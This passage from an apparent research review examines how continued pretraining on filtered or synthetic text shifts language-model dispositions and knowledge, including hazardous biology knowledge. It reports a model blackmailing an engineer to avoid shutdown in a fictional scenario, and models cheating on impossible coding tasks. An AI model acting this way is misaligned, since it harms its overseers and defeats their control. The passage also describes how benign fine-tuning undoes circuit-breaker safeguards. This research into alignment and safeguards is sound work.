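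The personality tests also suggest a fairly narrow change. In base models, aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Chat training removed most of the differences. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on the dark traits, and close to chance on personality questions generally. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had too little information about how an AI system is supposed to behave. If so, a filter meant to change a disposition also removed some knowledge that the disposition depended on.

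### What the continuation run leaves untested

The large late drop, from 44.7% to 0.9%, came from adding documents about well-behaved AI systems. Tice and colleagues never continued training the unfiltered model on filtered text alone, so the result does not show whether such training can change a model's values.

With the aligned documents also present, filtering the data from the start lowered the misaligned share on the article questions among base models. It fell from 9.2% to 4.2% when the documents ran throughout training, and from 6.0% to 2.3% when they came only in midtraining. In the continuation setting, filtering did not lower the base model's rate, which was 0.9% without filtering and 2.8% with it. After chat training, the filtered continuation model's rate was slightly lower than the unfiltered model's with no system prompt (11.9% against 15.2%) and slightly higher with a prompt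 describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless (12.4% against 9.4%).

This is weak evidence that filtering is useless, because a model that already picks the misaligned action less than 1% of the time has almost no room to improve, even if the filter helps. On the article questions, the added documents in the aligned continuation moved the model about 3.2 times as far as filtering from the start did (a g of 3.2).

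The missing runs would continue the unfiltered model once on filtered text and once on unfiltered text. Together they should cost a few hundred dollars at most, before any chat training. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a complete model at about $35,000, and 1 billion tokens is less than a five-hundredth of its training data.

The knowledge scores are also easy to overread. After aligned continuation and chat training, accuracy on PopQA, which asks for single facts about people, places and works, was 10%, against 11% for the unfiltered model. MMLU accuracy fell from 53% to 47%, a loss of about a fifth of the margin over guessing. A disposition seems to have moved by 44 points while factual recall hardly moved.

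But the PopQA score started at 11%, so it had little room to fall, and nothing in the added documents targeted or contradicted the facts in either test. Half of the continuation text was replay from a midtraining mix that included multiple-choice questions, which would help a model keep its exam skills. The MMLU loss may also be noise, because the score stayed at 52% after continuation on misaligned documents, and after continuation on aligned documents when the starting model was the filtered one.

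### How far the shift spreads

A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly in a conversation, or when it has tools and a task to finish. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with the same synthetic documents. Korbak and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents. They then trained both resulting models, and a third trained without the documents, on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

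On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and sometimes much better. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. On tests with tools, such as impossible coding tasks that may lead a model to cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

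The result doesn't fit well with the idea that a model simply copies the AI characters it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behavior more readily in later training. If so, removing stories about misbehaving AI systems could even make good behavior harder to train.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports wider effects from different documents. The researchers, at Claude's developer Anthropic, wanted to stop its models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model faces being shut down. They trained a base model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), then gave it a small amount of general chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the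 stories were not about blackmail and many described only ordinary difficult conversations.

This part of the work amounts to continued pretraining, since it trains a base model to predict ordinary-looking documents. The better-known results in the same report come from fine-tuning on chat transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three scenarios that tempt it to misbehave fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of transcripts, in which the assistant advises users on their own dilemmas, worked about as well and gave the best result on a separate automated audit.

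Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and working code. Anthropic's documents also put much more weight on a character's reasons and outlook than OpenAI's did.

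Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned about the desired traits before it acquired them. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training the model on made-up forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with those traits. Early versions got better at naming the traits when asked questions such as "What are three important values?", but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioral tests. This is the opposite order from what we would see if dispositions always changed first. But the result is about learning, and a model might learn facts easily and still lose them slowly.

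### Measuring the spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a disposition spreads. They fine-tuned five chat models on questions and answers from one domain, such as bad medical advice, and checked how often the same behavior appeared in another, such as home repairs. Because they used supervised fine-tuning on models that already had chat training, their results are only indirect evidence about continued pretraining.

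If p is the rate of the behavior in the training domain and q the rate in the other domain, the results lie close to the line

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of domains. With an invented α of −0.5 and β of 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. Raising the medical rate to 90% would raise the other to 61%.

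Roughly the same line fit models of different sizes and from different developers. When a model was left out of the fit, the line still explained a median of 67% of the variation in its unsafe behavior and 94% of the variation in its sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). Changing the learning rate, the training length or the usual restraints on training mostly moved a model along the line, and reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned.

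The exception was which layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, unsafe behavior spread less for the same amount of learning in the training domain. For bad medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, with roughly equal rates in both domains. Dispositions therefore differ a good deal, and a continued pretraining experiment on one may not predict the results for another.

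Other recent reports disagree about how well good behavior generalizes. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Neither report isolates the effect of continued pretraining, since the first is about reinforcement learning and the second summarizes a research team's experience with alignment training in general.

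### How easily later training reverses the shift

A disposition that moves easily may move back just as easily. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a fictional task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a Charter, a set of rules about fairness and qualifications that never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, plus an equal amount of general text.

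After general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was right. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the documents evidently determined which motive each model followed.

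Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model followed the Charter only 13% of the time after this change, but its knowledge of the Charter's clauses was about the same as before, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the Charter cut the profit-seeking model's rate of profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

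This is about the closest the evidence in this area comes to a direct comparison, because the disposition and the knowledge came from the same documents and went through the same later training. The disposition collapsed while the knowledge remained. But the 164 examples contradicted the disposition and not the knowledge. An equal test would also have included examples that misstated the Charter's rules. Most of the results also come from a single run per condition.

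The documents had a limited effect even when every example assignment favoured the Charter. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the Charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses with documents that only described this in general terms.

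Training on text that doesn't mention a value can also weaken it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction samples, the first model had lost its advantage.

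The study used only 26 test questions, and a language model graded the answers. The initial comparison was also uneven, since the first model was trained on about 27 times as many tokens on the subject as the second. Even so, the later fall is one of the few cases in which unrelated training weakened a disposition.

Tice and colleagues saw no such fading. They trained their finished chat models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the misalignment rates barely changed. In a shorter run of this kind, reported in an early draft, some models drifted back towards the rates they had before chat training. The results may differ from those of the animal study because Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught the value with about 5 million tokens and trained a small set of added parameters, while Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million synthetic tokens and updated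 the whole model.

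## What happens to ordinary facts when training continues without them?

In the animal-compassion study, a value that the model had just learned faded during unrelated training. Newly learned facts fade too, and researchers have measured how quickly. There is much less evidence about facts that a model learned long ago and that appeared many times in its training data.

### How quickly an invented fact fades

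Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used invented facts to be sure the model had not already been trained on them. GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers then resumed pretraining an early version of OLMo and inserted the passages into the ordinary text.

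The model was trained on 40 of the passages ten times each in the same words, once every 100 steps (a step is one update of the parameters). It was trained on another 40 ten times each in different paraphrases, and on the last 40 only once. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 more steps, or about 6 billion tokens. This tests withholding almost in isolation, because ordinary web text neither repeats nor contradicts claims about the politics of a fictional Mars.

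To follow each fact, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of the words that completed a sentence about it. This jumped after each exposure and then sank. Let ℓ₀ be the log-probability before the first exposure, ℓ₁ its peak just after the last one, and ℓ(t) its value t steps after the peak. The share of the gain that remains is

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

Plotted against the logarithm of t, this share falls in nearly a straight line, so that

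R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

The paper calls this a power law, although strictly it is a logarithmic decay. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits its other figures.

For sentences repeated word for word, the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining lost a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps (a = 0.25). On the fitted line, about 80% of the gain remains after 15 steps, 55% after 150 and 30% after 1,500. The line would reach zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens, but that is about 17 times the length of the experiment.

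These figures are shares of a gain in log-probability, so the loss in ordinary probability is steeper. If the passages had made the right words 1,000 times as likely, keeping 30% of the gain would leave them only about 8 times as likely. Such a model may still slightly favour the right answer without ever producing it. Chang and colleagues did not test what their models would write.

### Repetition, batch size and learning rate

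Repeating a passage word for word produced a larger gain than paraphrasing it, but the gain also faded faster (a = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for paraphrasing). By the end of the run, the remaining gains were about the same. Conclusions that required combining several sentences from a passage were the hardest to learn and usually the slowest to fade.

Batch size, the amount of text in each update, made a bigger difference. When the researchers cut it from 2,048 sequences to 128, a rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and the projected point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that drop occurs because the smaller batch fits 16 times as many updates into the same text. Counted in updates, the point of complete loss fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Even so, an inexpensive experiment with small batches could erase facts after far less text than a developer's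 run would need.

A lower learning rate seems to slow forgetting. The checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens forgot more slowly than the earlier ones, but the difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate again for continued pretraining, as many runs do, will probably speed up forgetting.

Each invented fact appeared in training at most ten times, within 1,000 steps. A well-known fact, the kind a filter would usually target, may have appeared thousands of times over the whole of pretraining, so the forgetting curve for the invented facts does not show how long a well-known one would last.

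### Knowledge lost to code and mathematics

The best evidence on older knowledge comes from models that developers have specialised. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5, a family of general models from Alibaba, with versions given continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Such text presumably contains little about law or history, so it leaves out much of what the tests covered. But nobody deliberately removed those facts from the text or checked which ones remained in it.

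Harmon and colleagues compared the answers question by question, because average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. For example, a hypothetical drop from 60% to 58% could mean that the model now gets 12% of all questions wrong that it previously got right, and 10% right that it previously got wrong.

Some of those changes will be luck. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and its accuracy is A, then it got a share (1 − A)/(k − 1) of the questions right by guessing. To estimate forgetting due to chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training:

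F_chance = (1 − A_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − A_after).

With four options, the invented example gives 0.4/3 × 0.42, or 5.6%. Subtracting this from 12% leaves 6.4% as real forgetting.

The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after training because it knows the same 46.7% of the answers each time and guesses the other 53.3%. If it guesses afresh each time, it will get 53.3% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 10%, of the questions right before and wrong after. The formula subtracts only 5.3%, because it uses the error rate for all questions (40%) instead of the error rate for guesses (75%). Real models don't guess this randomly, but some of the forgetting in the next table is probably luck.

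The last column therefore gives the estimated share of questions each model answered from knowledge, after removing lucky guesses from its overall accuracy. This estimate is less sensitive to the problem because lucky gains and losses mostly cancel out.

| Continued on | Parameters | Forgotten | Newly correct | Known before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3 billion | 6.8% | 5.1% | 51% → 48% |
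| Code | 7 billion | 7.6% | 6.2% | 60% → 58% |
| Code | 14 billion | 8.0% | 4.2% | 72% → 66% |
| Code | 32 billion | 6.4% | 5.1% | 75% → 72% |
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% | 60% → 50% |

The code models kept most of their measured knowledge. The mathematics model lost much more, especially on a group of subjects that included history, law, geography and philosophy. Its measured knowledge of those subjects fell from 74% to 50%, a loss of about a third, while the 7-billion-parameter code model's fell only from 74% to 68%. Continued pretraining on narrow text can therefore cause a large drop in factual scores, although these results do not show whether the models lost the facts themselves.

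### Removing 500 facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied whether facts a model learns in English become available in Persian. They started from a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and some code, and continued pretraining it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed chosen facts from the text used for continued pretraining and added a control for the amount of text removed.

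They chose 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as where a person died or which company developed a product. Each fact has a subject and an object, such as Albert Einstein and Princeton. They then removed the facts from the Persian text at three strengths:

- The lightest filter removed only sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object.
- A stricter filter removed every sentence that mentioned the subject.
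- The third version replaced every sentence about the subject with a neutral one that still contained the name.

The control data had about as much text removed at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned any of the subjects or objects. Each test question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%, and the wrong answers were close to the right one.

| Persian text used | Text removed | Score in Persian | Score in English |
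|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| Full corpus | – | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| Neutral sentences about the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 52.2% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 54.2% |

The Persian scores measure learning, because the starting model had never been trained on Persian. Removing random text did not lower the scores, while removing a similar amount of text about the subjects lowered them by 14 points, so the drop came from the missing facts. The lightest filter left much of the learning intact. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picked up facts from neighbouring sentences, in which case a filter that looks for a whole fact in one sentence will miss a lot.

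The English scores, where forgetting would show up, barely changed. After the strictest removal, the model got 18 fewer of the 500 facts right than the starting model. But the model trained on the full Persian corpus got 13 fewer right, so the removal accounts for only about 5 facts, which could easily be chance.

We define g as the share of the gap between unfiltered and filtered models that continued training closes. The right starting point is the model trained on the full corpus, which scored 52.6% before continued training and 51.6% after. A model trained only on Persian scored 32.8% in English, and we use it as a crude substitute for a model that never saw the facts in English. This gives g = (52.6 − 51.6)/(52.6 − 32.8), or about 0.05.

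The training text still covered these facts, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that facts survive filtered continued pretraining. About 12% of the text was replay from the original English and code corpora, and Oji and colleagues did not filter this replay. It had 4.4% as many tokens as the original pretraining. The typical subject with no special link to Iran appeared about 196,000 times in the original English text. If the replay was a representative sample, that subject appeared about 8,600 more times during continued pretraining.

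The replay made sense for the study's question, since the model had to keep its English knowledge in order to transfer it to Persian. A clean test of forgetting would also remove text about the subjects of the 500 facts from the English replay. The dataset already lists their English names, so this would take little extra work.

### Lost, hard to reach or generally damaged

When a model gets a question wrong after continued pretraining, it may have lost the fact, it may still hold the fact but no longer produce it in the test's format, or the training may have damaged its abilities in general. Only a lost fact is evidence that the filter removed knowledge.

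Harmon and colleagues found that the specialised models seemed to have forgotten far more when given a chat-style prompt with no examples than when the prompt included a few worked examples. Without examples, many replies contained computer code that obscured the answer, even to a simple question about an American president. The table above comes from the fairer test with worked examples, but some facts counted as lost might still be recovered with another prompt.

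Models can also get worse at answering questions about facts they are repeatedly trained on. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained chat models on about 9,000 current Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After every pass through the pages, they asked ten questions about each person or place. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo chat model, average recall rose from 41% to 45% after two passes, then fell to 35% after ten, even though perplexity on the pages improved from 8.3 after two passes to 7.7 after ten.

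Results for individual subjects were more erratic: the model repeatedly gained and lost the ability to answer most questions about the same person or place. In a longer run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 100 main pages for 100 passes. Its recall began at 30%, peaked at about 38% within five passes and later settled between 20% and 23%.

Missing text can't explain these losses, since the pages contained the answers. But the models had already been through chat training, and Mousavi and colleagues trained them further on raw documents, which may have weakened their tendency to give short, direct answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's recall stayed at about 51%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66% to 38%. That drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the scoring program took the first letter from A to D in the reply, so a model that stopped answering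 with a single letter could lose marks on questions it could still answer correctly.

General damage is a greater risk when the learning rate is high, because each update changes the parameters more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, continued training OLMo from several checkpoints on biomedical abstracts. Later checkpoints learned invented facts less well, and their scores fell more on six tests of science and common sense. In the main runs, the learning rate was 0.0004, about four times the rate that the 7-billion-parameter model had reached after 1.5 trillion tokens. The learning rate therefore rose more for later checkpoints, which might explain some of their extra losses.

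It probably doesn't explain all of them, because Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern at rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Their explanation is that a model increasingly relies on a smaller part of its internal memory as pretraining goes on, so new training keeps overwriting that part. When they made the less active part of a finished model respond more strongly, the model generally learned more and forgot less. Most continued pretraining on filtered text starts from a finished model, which this evidence suggests is the most easily damaged starting point.

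A few measurements can separate the three explanations. A control run on unfiltered text at the same learning rate would cause the same general damage. If the model recalls a fact when the prompt is changed or includes examples, it had not lost that fact. For facts that no prompt recovers, measuring how quickly the model relearns them can show whether traces remain.

### When the facts themselves change

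Parameters carried over between training runs can also preserve facts that are no longer true. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained series of small language models on sentences about where 2,000 invented people live. In the main comparison, 30% of each new generation's training text stated the current facts, and the previous model wrote the rest. Some series started each generation from the original pretrained parameters, while others started from the previous generation's parameters, as in continued pretraining.

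When nobody moved house, the models with inherited parameters named the right city for 65% of people, compared with 19% for those that started from scratch. Even models that started from scratch but trained only on current, human-written text scored only 55%. Half of the invented people appeared only about once in a full set of such text, so the inherited parameters must have preserved many facts through generations in which the fresh text didn't mention them.

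When 40% of people moved between generations, the accuracy of models with inherited parameters fell to 28%. For another 21% of people, these models named a city where the person used to live, compared with 8% for models trained from scratch. Old facts therefore persisted to some extent, even though some of the new text contradicted them. This is only suggestive evidence about filtering, because the models had just 125 million parameters and the text restated some of the facts in every generation.

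Inherited parameters preserved rare words less well. Le repeated the experiment with real research abstracts and compared each series with models trained only on fresh abstracts. Models with inherited parameters gave rare words about 44% of the probability the comparison models gave them, while models that started again gave them 62%. Earlier models produced 70% of the training text, so errors in that text may have caused some of the loss.

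### Which facts are most at risk

Rare facts are at risk because the model has learned them only weakly. Chang and colleagues argue that a model may never learn a fact if it appears so seldom that each gain fades before the next mention. The Persian study fits this argument. Its subjects from the Persian-speaking world typically appeared only 284 times in the English text, and after the strictest removal the model scored 21% on them in English, about the same as guessing. A test made up of such facts would show little forgetting because the model had barely learned them.

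Frequency of mention mattered less than we might expect in the Wikipedia experiment. Between the start and the tenth pass, OLMo's recall fell by 6 points for both the most frequently mentioned people and places (from 49% to 43%) and the less frequent ones (from 33% to 27%). The less frequent group lost somewhat more as a share of its starting score. But even that group included names such as Michelle Obama and Ed Sheeran, so the result is weak evidence about truly obscure facts.

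A short filtered run is much more likely to weaken facts from the last stage of training than older ones, because forgetting is fastest soon after the model last sees a fact. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the time since exposure grows elevenfold for a fact that the model last saw 100 steps before the run. With a decay constant of 0.25, the formula predicts a loss of 26% of the original gain. For a fact that the model last saw 10,000 steps before the run, the time grows by only a tenth and the predicted loss is 1%. The second figure extrapolates well beyond the range that Chang and colleagues measured, but the difference is large enough to matter.

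The compassion for animals that faded quickly had also been learned recently, so its loss does not show that values are more fragile than facts. A fair comparison would require teaching a model a value and a set of facts at the same time, then continuing training on text that mentions neither.

A model is also more likely to lose a fact when the later text never mentions it. Replay protects against this, and stray mentions that a filter misses can too. To test whether withholding a fact removes it, an experimenter therefore has to count how often it still appears in the whole training mix, including the replay.

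## Does hazardous technical knowledge survive?

The Persian study removed 500 facts from the new text but left them in the replay data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology more thoroughly, removing it from both the pretraining and the annealing data. Their main results show how much a filter can keep a model from learning when it is applied from the start. One of their side experiments resembles a short run of continued pretraining on filtered text, and it suggests that hazardous knowledge survives such a run, though nobody seems to have published a long one.

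### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data, and changed only the filter. The strict filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used a classifier to restore some of these. The lightest version required much higher classifier confidence to reject a document, so it removed only 0.9% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the annealing documents.

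The table combines their results with the lightest filter's score, which comes from *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a web page by EleutherAI, the research group that released the models. The last column averages scores on a broad exam (MMLU) and three tests of reading and common sense.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, fill-in | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
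| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |
| Lightest | Lightest | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

A model that guessed would score 25% on both biology tests. The strict filter lowered the fill-in score to that level but left the multiple-choice score at about 35%. General scores hardly changed. Each biology score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the differences among the four stricter combinations mean little.

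The lightest filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strict filter, but it lowered the score on each test by roughly 60% as much. Most of the measured knowledge therefore seems to come from a small set of documents, as Ruis and colleagues' work on factual questions would suggest.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazards from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless material. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering reduced its margin over chance by a third. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter reduced the margin on their multiple-choice test by 42%.

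They also found that a better classifier doesn't always make a better filter. A large language model was the most accurate of their classifiers on labelled examples, but using it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged slightly raised the hazard score. They suspect that their synthetic labelled examples differed too much from real web documents.

### Measuring the loss in compute

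Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering in units of computing power. Their models were too small to show much dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They dropped whole documents in one version and replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder in another. The second method also removes medical sentences from otherwise unrelated articles.

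Their measure compares losses, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Let L_u(C) be the loss on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with an amount of compute C, and L_f(C) the loss of a filtered one. The slowdown is the number k for which

L_f(C) = L_u(C / k).

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters. The model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. The model trained without medical tokens did about as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters when developers balance model size and training length efficiently, so the equivalent unfiltered models would have about 330 million and 22 million parameters, respectively.

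A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller change in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is invented for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher loss. Still, the larger models showed larger slowdowns, so small experiments may understate what filtering from the start can achieve. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance.

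Filtering from the start of pretraining seems to limit a model's knowledge more easily than its dispositions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect much the same. The claim about continued pretraining is the opposite, that training on filtered text changes dispositions more readily than it removes knowledge.

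### Teaching the material back

To test whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge or only failed to show it, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, the kind the test's developers had used to write the questions. Two passes came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model's score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. By contrast, knowledge that developers suppress after pretraining often returns with very little retraining.

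Relearning looks much faster on another measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most heavily medical documents, a fifth of all tokens, from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. When they then trained the model on medical papers, its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's after only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

Such a small amount of text can't contain much medical knowledge. The model more likely picked up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which account for much of what it needs to predict them. The tests used by O'Brien and colleagues require particular answers, which took far longer to learn. An experimenter who relied on loss alone could conclude that filtering had removed almost nothing, or that a model had relearned a subject through continued pretraining when it had relearned only the subject's vocabulary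 and style.

The method of suppression also affects how much training is needed to recover the knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi added regular updates during pretraining that pushed the model away from medical text, the model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, or 20 times as many. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method. Undoing document removal took 1.5 times as many, so by this measure document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning.

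Researchers also dispute what slow relearning proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtered models may relearn more slowly partly because of how their parameters are scaled, and not only because they lack the information.

### A short run on Wikipedia

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to test whether benign fine-tuning would undo a safeguard. They used the same settings as in the relearning test. For an unfiltered model, this is in effect a short run of continued pretraining on filtered text, because WikiText contains little or none of the hazardous material.

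The comparison included models with a safeguard called circuit breaking. To apply it, the researchers added a small set of parameters to the finished unfiltered model and trained them to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text while leaving its activity on harmless text unchanged. The strongest version scored 24.4% on the fill-in test, the same as the model with the strict filter, so ordinary prompts did not distinguish the suppressed model from the one that had never learned the material.

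During training on WikiText, the filtered models' biology scores did not change, but the suppressed models' scores rose quickly and their safeguard soon stopped working. O'Brien and colleagues also plot the unfiltered model's scores but don't discuss them.

The suppressed models still provide evidence about the unfiltered model because they contain its parameters. Their scores rose during training on text that did not measurably improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The knowledge must therefore have been in the parameters already, and much of it survived both the suppression and the further training.

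It is harder to say how much continued training the knowledge can survive. The run lasted around 12,000 updates, or at most about 400 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training. The learning rate was 0.00002, a fifteenth of the peak rate in pretraining, and models forget more slowly at low learning rates. Continued training on billions of tokens of filtered text, with the learning rate raised again, would be a much harder test.

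The result is also a reason to start from a base model without safety training. Many released models have had such training, and if it only suppressed hazardous knowledge, continued pretraining on text with no hazardous content could still raise the hazard score. In that case g, the share of the gap that continuation closes, would be negative.

### The missing training run

Neither the published grid nor EleutherAI's full list of 18 models includes a model that combines unfiltered pretraining with filtered annealing. The full list does include the unfiltered model from before annealing, so another group could anneal it on filtered text.

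Scores from before and after annealing give some idea of what this run would have to achieve.

| Model | Multiple choice, before → after | Fill-in, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered throughout | 38.3% → 43.0% | 36.1% → 36.3% |
| Strict filter throughout | 33.3% → 35.4% | 25.7% → 24.4% |

On the fill-in test, 10.4 points of the final 11.9-point gap already existed at the end of pretraining. Annealing added almost nothing to the unfiltered model's score, although nearly a quarter of the annealing text was academic papers. Filtering only the annealing text would therefore prevent little new learning, and could close the gap only by removing knowledge the model had gained in pretraining.

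The multiple-choice score rose during annealing in both models, including the one whose annealing data had no flagged biology. The annealing mix contained many instruction-style questions and answers, so both models probably got better at taking the test. The fill-in test would therefore measure forgetting better than the multiple-choice test in the missing run.

Annealing also lowered the unfiltered model's score from 63% to 47% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. A late stage of training can evidently change a score substantially for reasons unrelated to filtering.

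No later study seems to have run this exact experiment. The nearest result is in an appendix by Rathi and Radford, who trained models of up to 521 million parameters and began filtering at different points in training. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective than using it throughout, so a 100-fold slowdown, for example, would shrink to about 10-fold.

Some effect remained, but it may reflect reduced learning rather than forgetting, since a model that trains on medical text for only the first 40% of the run has less chance to learn medicine. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare the model's medical loss when filtering began with its loss at the end. A rise would indicate forgetting, while a loss that stopped improving would mean that the filter had prevented further learning. Rathi and Radford also kept the medical tokens as context during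 these runs and only stopped training the model to predict them.

Three other studies seem relevant but address different questions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the models trained only on safe data before a delayed intervention, so they did not first learn the harmful material. Glarou and Jaggi varied when active suppression began, but filtered the ordinary training text throughout. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how difficult it is to recover a lost ability in models of several sizes, but also filters from the start.

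### What the hazard test measures

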